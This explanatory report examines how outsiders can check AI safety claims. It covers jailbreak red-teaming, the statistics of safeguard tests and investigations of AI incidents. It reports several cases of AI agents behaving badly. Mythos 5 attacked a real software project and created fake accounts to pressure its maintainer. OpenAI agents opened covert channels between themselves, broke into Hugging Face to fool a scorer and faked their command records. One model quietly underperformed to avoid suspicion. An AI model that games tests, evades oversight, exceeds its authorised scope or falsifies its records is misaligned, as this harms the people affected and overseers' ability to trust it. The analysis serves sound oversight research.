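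*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports on a study by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations and notebooks. It examines how people with AI chose DNA fragments for the assembly task, a choice that a computer should be able to help with. According to the original analysis, 56 people requested the right fragments, but only 12 of them succeeded. Many of the 56 had ordered several fragments and then used the wrong ones, so clumsy laboratory work may have been less of an obstacle than those figures suggested.

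Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 people who used both the right fragments and the right method, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29) instead of 21 per cent (12 of 56). They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that these models handle badly written questions much better than the older ones did. They expect future trials may find more uplift. This is a reasonable inference, but nobody has shown that better advice would have brought the misled participants through the remaining steps.

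Participants may not have used even the 2025 models well. They had four hours of training before the trial, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although models can sometimes identify what is wrong with an experiment from one. However, participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

AI has helped beginners much more with biology tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. Yet the models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that many novices got less from the models than they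 could have. A trial measures what a model and its user can do together, so its result can become outdated as people learn to use AI better, even if the model stays the same.

Not all the newer evidence points towards greater danger. In the *BenchBench-Cloning* results from October 2026, GPT-6 Astra still failed most of its attempts to write a complete protocol. Its errors were usually in details that an experienced biologist would routinely check and a novice might miss, and were seldom due to gaps in basic knowledge.

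A trial of the newest models would help to settle this, but it would probably be out of date by the time it finished. One of the 2025 trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), counted four new frontier models launched while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. The researcher proposes running such trials about every six months to check whether the quicker tests that companies run at each release still predict what people can do. That works if a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result but, as METR acknowledges, not if the release is irreversible, as with published weights.

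### Attacking the safeguards

Once a model can give dangerous help, testers most need to find out whether anyone can get that help from the public version. Red-teamers try to break a system to find its faults before an enemy does. Some work by hand, and others write software to do it. When a model refused a dangerous request, UK AISI's red team had a program send it thousands of prompts until it complied, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Star.

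Under a bounty programme, a company pays outsiders who bring it a working jailbreak. Bounties attract a wide range of people, but their results are harder to interpret than those of a planned test, because the company hears about successes and may not know how many people tried seriously and gave up. The prize also has to be large enough to attract skilled attackers, some of whom could sell a good jailbreak elsewhere.

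Testers also have to decide how many harmful requests a jailbreak must unlock before they call it universal. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research non-profit FAR.AI, sets the threshold at more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

FAR.AI built software that combines known jailbreak techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It estimated how much an attacker using the same software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. For xAI's Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 for a jailbreak covering every field in the test and $24 for one covering only hacking. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or for Fable 5, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

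These figures are most useful for comparing companies, because FAR.AI attacked all four models in the same way. They are less useful as a measure of absolute safety, and FAR.AI says its result is "not a certificate of safety". The headline prices assume a low-effort attacker, and for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold.

### What government testers found

UK AISI reports how long its red team needs to break each system. Davies (2025), who leads the team, said in *State of Jailbreaks* that this time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months, but that the team had still broken every system it tested. Davies also found that a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks. Companies therefore cannot expect safeguards to improve automatically as models do, and have to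 work on them directly.

The UK government described the change as a roughly 40-fold improvement between generations of models. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* limits this claim to the best-protected models and certain kinds of malicious request. Within one set of tests, Davies gave figures of about five hours for requests related to biological weapons and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A company that quoted only the first figure would accurately describe its strongest defence but give a misleading impression of the rest.

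In 2026 the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and developed a universal jailbreak for hacking requests in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked, The Decoder reported. Any claim that the updates fixed the weakness therefore relies on OpenAI's own account.

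Six hours is less than the seven Davies had reported for the strongest systems of 2025. The red team had gained experience and better software in the meantime, and the two figures may concern different kinds of request, so the drop does not prove that safeguards got worse. An hour count is hard to interpret without knowing how many people worked on the attack, what tools they used and what the company had told them.

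Testers can find more weaknesses when a company gives them more access and information. Between May and August 2025, OpenAI gave Britain's AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards, models without any safeguards, and internal guidance on its safety policies, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic gave both British and American government researchers access to its models and classifiers. The institute says its work on biological safeguards with the two companies revealed dozens of weaknesses, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. An outside attacker without that help might have struggled to find some of them from a normal account. They still matter, because details of how a safeguard works may leak, and a company would rather learn of a weakness while it can still fix it.

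OpenAI reports that its newer models are more robust to jailbreaks. On its own collection of hacking jailbreaks, it found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model itself has improved a lot, and separate classifiers may catch some of what it misses. OpenAI also retests Astra against jailbreaks it already knows, to check that old vulnerabilities are still fixed. Estimating how many vulnerabilities remain requires attacks that the company has never seen, and OpenAI runs new rounds of automated attacks for that purpose.

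### What follows when no attack succeeds

Suppose that testers make 300 attempts to get past a safeguard and every one fails. The success rate may be zero, but it may also be low enough for 300 attempts to have missed it. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which 300 failures in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

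(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives 300 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3 ÷ 300, or 1 per cent. Statisticians use the name "rule of three" for the general result that, after *n* independent failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on the success rate is about 3 ÷ *n*.

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of getting past a safeguard, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Testers need about 30,000 independent attempts, all of them failures, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Even then, an attacker who uses software to make 30,000 attempts might get through.

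The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but real attackers work out what caused each refusal and change the next attempt, so the two-hundredth is likely to be much better than the first. Once they find a universal jailbreak, they can reuse and share it, and the success rate jumps from almost nothing to nearly 100 per cent. Companies also adapt by closing accounts and fixing weaknesses, which can make later attempts less likely to work.

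The testers' attempts may not be independent either. If all 300 are slight rewordings of a single idea, they may be worth no more than one attempt. After one failed attempt, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the success rate is 95 per cent. The number of prompts alone is therefore a poor measure of a safeguard's strength. Readers also need to know how many different ideas the testers tried, how skilled they were and whether they could build on partial successes. Time spent by a capable team is usually a better measure, because it includes time spent learning.

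Large automated tests have a similar difficulty. OpenAI warns in its GPT-5.6 system card that results vary more when the simulated attacker has a large budget. Both the model and the software that grades its answers then have to withstand the attack, and a clever prompt can fool either one.

### Missed attacks and blocked legitimate requests

Companies can make a safeguard stricter to miss fewer attacks, but it will then block more legitimate requests. The balance is difficult because attackers are rare. In a hypothetical example, a company receives a million questions about biology, of which 100 are malicious. A strict classifier catches 99 per cent of the malicious questions and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the others. It blocks 99 questions from attackers and about 10,000 from students, doctors and researchers, so more than 99 per cent of the questions it blocks are legitimate.

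A looser setting might catch 90 per cent of malicious questions and block only 0.1 per cent of the rest. It would stop about 1,000 legitimate questions instead of 10,000, but let through nine more malicious ones. The strict setting is clearly better if each of those nine could lead to an epidemic, but hard to defend if they are requests for information in any textbook. The right setting therefore depends on the possible harm, even when the classifier's accuracy is the same.

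Companies can avoid part of this trade-off by restricting some users more than others. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to be more cautious with accounts flagged as potentially high-risk, so other users need not face the same restrictions. This helps only if the flags are accurate, and an attacker can open a new account. Experience with running safeguards may help more. METR argues that companies should introduce them before they are urgently needed, because criticism from customers and testers lets companies block fewer scientific questions by mistake.

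A safeguard test should report missed attacks and blocked legitimate requests for the same version at the same setting. Otherwise, a company could report missed attacks from a strict setting and blocked requests from a loose one. The harmless requests in the test should also be hard to distinguish from harmful ones. Almost any classifier will allow a request for a cake recipe, so a score based on such requests doesn't measure how often the classifier would block a working virologist's legitimate questions.

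### Common faults and how to spot them

Four faults cause many misleading results. They can lead testers to overestimate or underestimate risk, and the same fault can make a model look dangerous in one test and its safeguards look strong in another.

| Fault | Effect on the result | Signs in a report |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Understates what the model can do | One attempt per task; refusals counted as inability; no account of the testers' training or prompts |
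| Model tested without its tools | Understates what the product can do | A chat-only test of a product that can search, run code or use other software |
| Outdated version | May overstate or understate the risk | No exact version or date; a model or safeguard updated after the test |
| Leaked test questions | Overstates ability in a capability test and protection in a safeguard test | Old, public questions; much lower scores on new, private ones |

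Weak elicitation is the easiest of the four to overlook, because a badly tested model and a weak one can get the same low score. A good report shows that extra effort had stopped raising the score, for example by showing that results levelled off between one, ten and a hundred attempts. If the score was still rising when the testing budget ran out, the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Better prompts may not help if the model deliberately underperforms because it has recognised the test.

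Leaked questions can make a model look more dangerous than it is on a capability test and safer than it is on a safeguard test. A model trained on the answers to a biology exam will score too high. If a company has trained its model to refuse the exact requests in a safeguard test, the model will pass but may still answer the same requests when they are reworded. Testers can check for leaks by writing new questions of similar difficulty and comparing the scores.

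A newer problem is cheating by the model itself. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. A model that reaches the goal through a fault in the test has not shown the skill the testers meant to measure, although finding the fault may also take skill. Automatic scoring will still record a success. A report is more trustworthy if someone has read the record of what the model did and given the score both with and without the successes that came from cheating.

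## Checking claims about a model's own conduct

A model that cheats on a hacking test gives its testers a poor measure of its skill but useful evidence about its conduct. Developers also make claims about conduct, for example that a model does not deceive its users or that it stays within its authorised task. These claims are harder to test than claims about ability, because one success proves that a model can write attack code, but no number of honest answers proves that it will always be honest. UK AISI explained in *Investigating models for misalignment* that testers have to find out whether a model actually will misbehave, not just what it can do.

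Misconduct may be too rare for a small test to catch. A model that sabotages one task in 10,000 would probably pass a test of 300 tasks, but if customers gave it a million tasks a day, it would sabotage about 100 of them.

A model's conduct also depends on the situation. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, it rated the model's behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. Seven weeks later, during a hacking exercise with an open internet connection, the model attacked a real software project. The June rating may still have been accurate for the situations Anthropic tested.

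Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Engineers had to write that software, but a language model may learn to tell tests from real work without anyone intending it. It might then behave better because it is being watched, or worse because it concludes that no real person can get hurt.

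### Varied scenarios

Testers usually begin by writing many scenarios that differ in the task, the temptation and the chance of getting caught. In one version, they start the model in the middle of a task where sabotage is already under way and see whether the model continues it. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, 3 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 0 per cent for Opus 4.7.

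These rates can be used to compare models, but they do not show how often a customer will encounter sabotage, because few customers hand over a task that is already partly sabotaged. The institute advised caution because its scenarios covered only some kinds of misconduct and because models were getting better at recognising tests. The zero rate for Opus 4.7 could therefore mean that the model behaves better, that it recognises the test more often, or both.

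### Replaying the Mythos 5 incident

In a replay, testers rebuild a situation that really happened, change one fact and run the model again many times. If its behaviour changes, that fact probably mattered.

UK AISI did this after one of its own tests went wrong. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026. The institute had asked models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated company network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure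 the maintainer into accepting it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

The institute had tested seven models in 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. If the 43 runs with Mythos 5 were among the 122, the other six models took unsanctioned actions in only one of their 79 runs. The open connection made the attack possible, but most models did not use it, though some may have been less able to.

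Mythos 5 had often written in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, which could have been an honest mistake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this in simulated copies of the original test and found that the model frequently reached the same conclusion and gave invalid reasons for it.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. If the model had attacked because it mistakenly believed it was in a simulation, this correction should have reduced the attacks. When the researchers asked the model directly, it often answered that an attack in that situation would harm real people, and it frequently attacked anyway. The simulation explanation therefore looks more like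 an excuse than the cause of the attacks.

A weakness of the replays is that the target really was simulated, so a model that disbelieved the correction would have been right. The direct questions partly answer this objection, but a model's answers may not match whatever guides it in the middle of a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation, because otherwise such a statement could excuse almost anything the model did in a test.

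Anthropic published its own assessment on the same day, 23 October. UK AISI had left the connection open, so it stood to gain if readers concentrated on the model, and Anthropic if they concentrated on the connection. Anthropic nevertheless called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", which is significant because it went against the company's own interest. Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

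They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. UK AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less and said more often that they were being tested. An earlier Anthropic assessment had found severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80 per cent for an earlier Mythos model, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Either better training or better recognition of the test would explain that drop, and 30 per cent is still a high rate of severe misconduct.

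Counting how often a model mentions being tested does not reliably measure how well it recognises tests. A model may recognise a test without writing so, and Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation when its targets were real. Testers would do better to show the model a mix of records from tests and ordinary use and measure how reliably it tells them apart. They could then make their scenarios more realistic until the model did no better than chance, and check whether the newer models still attacked less.

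### Searching the logs

Reviewing records of past work avoids the problem of artificial scenarios, because the model has already acted, but the number of records makes it difficult. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it discovered that the search had missed a set of tests with internet access, which included a fourth incident.

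Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, as *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that had them. The search found all four known incidents and nothing else as serious.

Finding the four known incidents again is a sensible check, but four is a small number, and a search designed after an incident is likely to be good at finding similar ones. The first step would have excluded any case where a model lied to its user without accessing the internet.

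Anthropic's four incidents also differ from UK AISI's because Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. That gives a model a better excuse for thinking its targets are fake, at least until it sees evidence that they aren't.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Starting on 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40 per cent of the programs.

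The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its hacking classifiers switched off. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

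Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and received more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI had shut down the research model, so they could not question it. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

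Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any exercise. They could have passed by submitting the flag, because OpenAI was not running an automated check on how they had obtained it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an automated scorer to check this, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. An AI system had classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found interest in the scorer in 97 of them and in solutions or other agents' records in 89. When it had to choose one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR had no time to check these classifications carefully and considered the two motives hard to separate.

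The agents could calculate every flag, and many were confident that their exercise was impossible, so stolen solutions would have been of limited use. This is perhaps better evidence of why they attacked than the percentages are. OpenAI had initially reported that its agents broke in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The agents' motive affects the remedy, because removing the impossible exercises might have taken away their main reason for attacking, while locking away the solutions would not have.

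The agents' reasoning also helps test the claim that a model stays within its authorised task. One agent wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's systems). METR found that such remarks were common and rarely changed what agents did. In three to six transcripts, an agent considered alerting a human, but none did.

Investigators can use written reasoning as evidence of motive only if the agents aren't falsifying it. METR looked for agents that manipulated their own reasoning to fool the scorer, and found none. But it found faked commands or results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent. The agents had learned to make their records show one command while the computer ran another. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

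METR's most useful check was whether the transcripts it had been given were complete. During its second visit, it took 100 random messages and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen were about Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of those to the 285 or so transcripts it had at the time. OpenAI repeated the exercise with more messages and concluded that the set contained roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied a larger set, in which METR traced 93 of 100 messages to a specific action and most of the others to a likely author. METR made one of the most important findings, that agents had faked commands, only after it received this larger set.

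The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was examining. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack, so the model might also have lied in its analysis. METR did not catch it lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

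METR did not examine three questions that were outside the agreed scope: whether the misconduct was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A developer would need to answer all three before claiming that its next model would behave better.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can look for evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises a case that Anthropic found in an early version of Mythos Preview. The model had accidentally seen an answer it was not allowed to use. It submitted the answer anyway, but widened its stated margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight". The model's internal activity at the time included patterns that researchers associate with avoiding suspicion and rationalising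 theft. Anthropic did not see this behaviour in the final version.

This is a small example of deliberate underperformance, since the model presented a less precise result than it could have. A model that did the same throughout a test of dangerous abilities would get a reassuringly low score. To detect this, testers can read the model's reasoning, examine its internal activity, or train it briefly on similar tasks. A sudden jump in the score after very little training suggests that the model already had the ability.

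Evidence from a model's internal activity also has limits. Researchers choose the labels for patterns of activity, and a pattern labelled "avoiding suspicion" might also become active when a model reads a detective story. Internal evidence is most convincing when it agrees with what the model did, as it does here. Outsiders without access to the weights have to trust the developer's account of what it found.

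### Watching models in use

Some misconduct appears only over long periods of real work. Anthropic ran a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's behaviour before letting it work widely as an agent inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use. The institute argues that developers should rely less on tests before release and more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to continue.

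Monitoring works only if somebody understands its results. On 4 July the OpenAI agents' heavy use of the package store caused an outage, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. It paused some tests, fixed the flaw that had given agents administrator access, and moved to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the agents' messages. Tests resumed on 7 July. By the following evening, agents had set up the message board they would use to coordinate the attack. OpenAI's repairs had not removed the models' tendency to look for such channels.

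Even good monitoring finds misconduct only after it has begun, which is too late if the damage is irreversible.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report

Developers combine these kinds of evidence into arguments, which outsiders can review without running any tests. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, prepared in February 2026, covers the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the work of people using it. Its argument includes three claims: that experience with earlier models and the way Anthropic trains them give little reason to expect dangerous goals, that an assessment of the model's behaviour found no such goals, and that the model was not capable of undermining that assessment.

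METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version dated 11 February. It disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the behavioural assessment, meaning the chance that it would detect a problem if there was one.

The conclusion depends heavily on that chance. In an invented example, there is a 10 per cent probability before testing that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency. The assessment finds nothing. If it detects such tendencies 90 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm, the remaining probability is:

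(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1 per cent

If a model has a 10 per cent chance of having a hidden fault, a test that detects such faults only 30 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm can't rule one out. After a clean result, the probability of a fault is still (0.1 × 0.7) ÷ (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9), or about 7 per cent. A developer can estimate the detection rate by training models to have hidden faults and seeing how many its testers find. But planted faults may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own.

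Anthropic revised the report, and METR reviewed the new version, dated 3 March. METR thought the report presented most of its evidence clearly, but it still found weak reasoning in several places, and its main disagreement remained. METR published both reviews and explained how they differed. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version, and promised another review if further changes materially affected its opinion.

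Later events gave METR's doubts some support. The fourth incident in Anthropic's logs involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026, before Anthropic wrote the report, but nobody found it until August, months after both reviews. Breaking into a system during a misconfigured test is not the same as sabotage, and the version was not the final one. Still, an assessment made without knowledge of such an incident can hardly be very sensitive.

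METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) considered Anthropic's claim that the risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. The reviewers had to assume on many points that Anthropic was answering in good faith, and they warned that their methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

### What lets outsiders check an inquiry

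Investigators can only examine records and models that are still available. When OpenAI erased the package store on 6 July, it destroyed the earlier messages, and METR saw just one transcript from before that date. OpenAI also encrypted the research model and barred its own researchers from using it. Containing a dangerous model is reasonable, but these restrictions prevented the kind of replay that UK AISI ran on Mythos 5. Developers could keep replay possible by storing a sealed copy of the model that investigators can run in a secure environment.

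When investigators state their method, others can find their mistakes. METR published its sample sizes, its sorting rules and several errors its AI analysts had made. Outsiders can't rerun the analysis without the transcripts, but OpenAI, which had them, reran it and confirmed that its first selection was incomplete.

The developer should also reply in public. OpenAI published a 37-page report on the same day as METR's 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking OpenAI's claims was outside METR's scope, so readers have to compare the two accounts themselves. Anthropic's reply to the UK AISI incident is more useful for testing the institute's conclusions because Anthropic analysed the same events separately.

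Freedom to disagree is the hardest condition to judge from outside. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, and it allowed no more than thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR said it noted every redaction important to its conclusions. It also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its findings, but readers cannot tell how the report would have differed without that worry.

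Readers who discussed *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong criticised the short period covered, the fixed list of questions and the use of GPT-5.6 Sol. One argued that nobody should call the report independent when OpenAI could edit it and decide whether to invite METR back. That goes too far, since METR obtained much more data by objecting to what it first received, and it published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. One of the investigators also published a personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which called the incident a major warning shot. But the objection about future access is serious. After the UK AISI incident, Anthropic paused some outside hacking tests, and eWeek reported that the company had kept its latest model out of the institute's pre-release testing.

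## Checking a claim whose evidence must stay secret

Some evidence would be harmful to publish, such as a working attack on bank encryption or a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. People who say they have such evidence have a good reason to withhold it, whether their claim is true or false. Outsiders can still check part of such a claim. The weakest method is to rely on somebody else's word, and stronger methods replace some of that trust with mathematics or hardware.

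### Confirmation by a trusted body

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

Two governments had already confirmed part of this. On 2 December the NSA, the US agency that makes and breaks codes, and two other US cybersecurity bodies confirmed in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They judged that these discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. A day later Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and that there was no immediate threat, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK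 cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

These confirmations are good evidence that the weaknesses are real. The NSA had a reason to keep quiet, because it can read more foreign messages when other countries use weak codes. The reassurance about the threat is weaker evidence. The US agencies reached their assessment in consultation with the companies, and the word "widespread" leaves room for attacks on a few valuable targets. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to exploit the discovery, but he said it would remain "the domain of national security", which does not rule out use by a hostile state. The NCSC learned of the discovery from the United States, and if it relied on the NSA's analysis, its confirmation adds little to the NSA's.

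Much of the companies' statement concerns post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms designed to withstand future quantum computers. NIST, the US standards body, has approved several of them. An outsider in December 2026 could check the companies' main claims only in part:

| Claim | What an outsider can check | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography in use has weaknesses | Two governments confirm a discovery | Which algorithms, and how much weaker they are |
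| The two companies found them separately | Nothing | The whole claim |
| There is no immediate threat to the public | Two governments broadly agree | What an attack would cost |
| NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected | The standards are public and use different mathematics | That the weaknesses do not carry over |
| The findings are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards | The papers are public, and the NCSC confirms that the discovery is separate | What the secret findings are |
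| The companies told the US government promptly | The government confirms that companies told it | How promptly, since they withhold the exact dates |
| They will move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027 | In time, which encryption their public services offer | The state of their internal systems |
| They are strengthening safeguards against helping with new attacks | How the public models respond to testers | Safeguards on internal models |

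Geller (2026) reported on 3 December in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. That is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders would also have seen no evidence if the companies had found a devastating attack and kept it secret.

### Hash commitments

A company can make its secret claim easier to check later by publishing a hash commitment. A hash function is a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters, called a digest. The widely used SHA-256 turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba. With a capital H, the digest begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a digest to an unknown file, or to find two files with the same SHA-256 digest.

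Suppose that a laboratory finishes a report on a dangerous flaw on 1 March and wants to be able to prove this later.

1. It saves the final report as a file, *d*.
2. It generates a long random number, *r*, and keeps it secret.
3. It joins the two and computes the digest, *h* = SHA-256(*r* followed by *d*).
4. It publishes *h* somewhere that records the date and that the laboratory cannot alter, such as a newspaper.
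5. Once the flaw is no longer dangerous, it publishes *r* and *d*. Anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with *h*.

The random number prevents outsiders from guessing the file's contents. If the file contained only the sentence "The flaw is in P-256" (a common encryption standard), an outsider could compute the digest of the same sentence for every well-known standard and see which one matched. A 256-bit random number creates far too many combinations to try.

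If the digests match, the report existed by 1 March and nobody has changed it since. The match does not show who wrote the report or that it is true, because a report full of errors produces an equally valid digest. A laboratory could also commit to two opposite predictions and later reveal only the correct one. To prevent this, it can keep a public, numbered list of all its commitments, with a date for revealing each.

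The December statement contains no digest. If each company had published a digest of its full report, readers could eventually have checked that neither changed its account after the announcement. To support the claim that they made their discoveries separately, each company would have had to commit to its findings before hearing of the other's. Even then, matching dates could not rule out an earlier leak between them.

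### Challenges set by a sceptic

People who claim they can break a code can prove it without revealing their method. A sceptic creates a new key, keeps it secret and asks them to recover it, or to forge a signature that only the key's holder should be able to make. Anyone can check the answer with ordinary software. The sceptic has to create the key because the claimants could otherwise use one they already knew.

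Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes two attacks found by Claude Mythos Preview, one that suits this kind of test and one that doesn't. HAWK, a method of signing digital documents, was a candidate for a future NIST standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Mythos found a better attack on it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, and no product uses HAWK.

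Anthropic published code that runs the attack. The code recovers keys within hours from a deliberately weakened version of HAWK that its designers had released as a challenge. Readers can check this by creating a key and running the code, without understanding the mathematics or trusting Anthropic.

The other attack is on AES, one of the most widely used ciphers. AES scrambles data in ten rounds when it uses its shortest keys, and Mythos attacked a version with seven. The new method is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one of its kind, but it still requires the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker. Nobody can run it, so anyone checking the claim has to follow the argument on paper. Mythos took a week to find the attack. Two Anthropic researchers, who were not experts in cryptography, then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct, and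 the company also consulted academics.

The secret weaknesses announced in December may be like the AES result. For example, a discovery might reduce the work of breaking a code from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁰⁰. Cryptographers would call the code broken, but a million machines each trying a trillion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years, so a sceptic could not test the claim by asking for the full code to be cracked. Sometimes the attack can be tested on a weakened version. Mythos also attacked a 13-round version of LEA, a cipher that normally has 24 rounds, and Anthropic can confirm that attack by choosing a random key and recovering it. Experts still have to judge whether success against a weakened cipher means anything for the full one.

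A similar test would work for a secret jailbreak. A sceptic could write new dangerous requests, and the person with the jailbreak could give the model's answers to an expert with permission to see them, without revealing the technique. The sceptic would also need the developer's records to check that the answers came from the model and not from a textbook or a different model without safeguards.

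### Proofs that hide the method

When nobody can run an attack, a machine-checked proof can replace much of the experts' work. Its writers write the mathematics in a language that a computer can check step by step. People still have to confirm that the theorem means what its writers claim, and reading the proof usually reveals the method.

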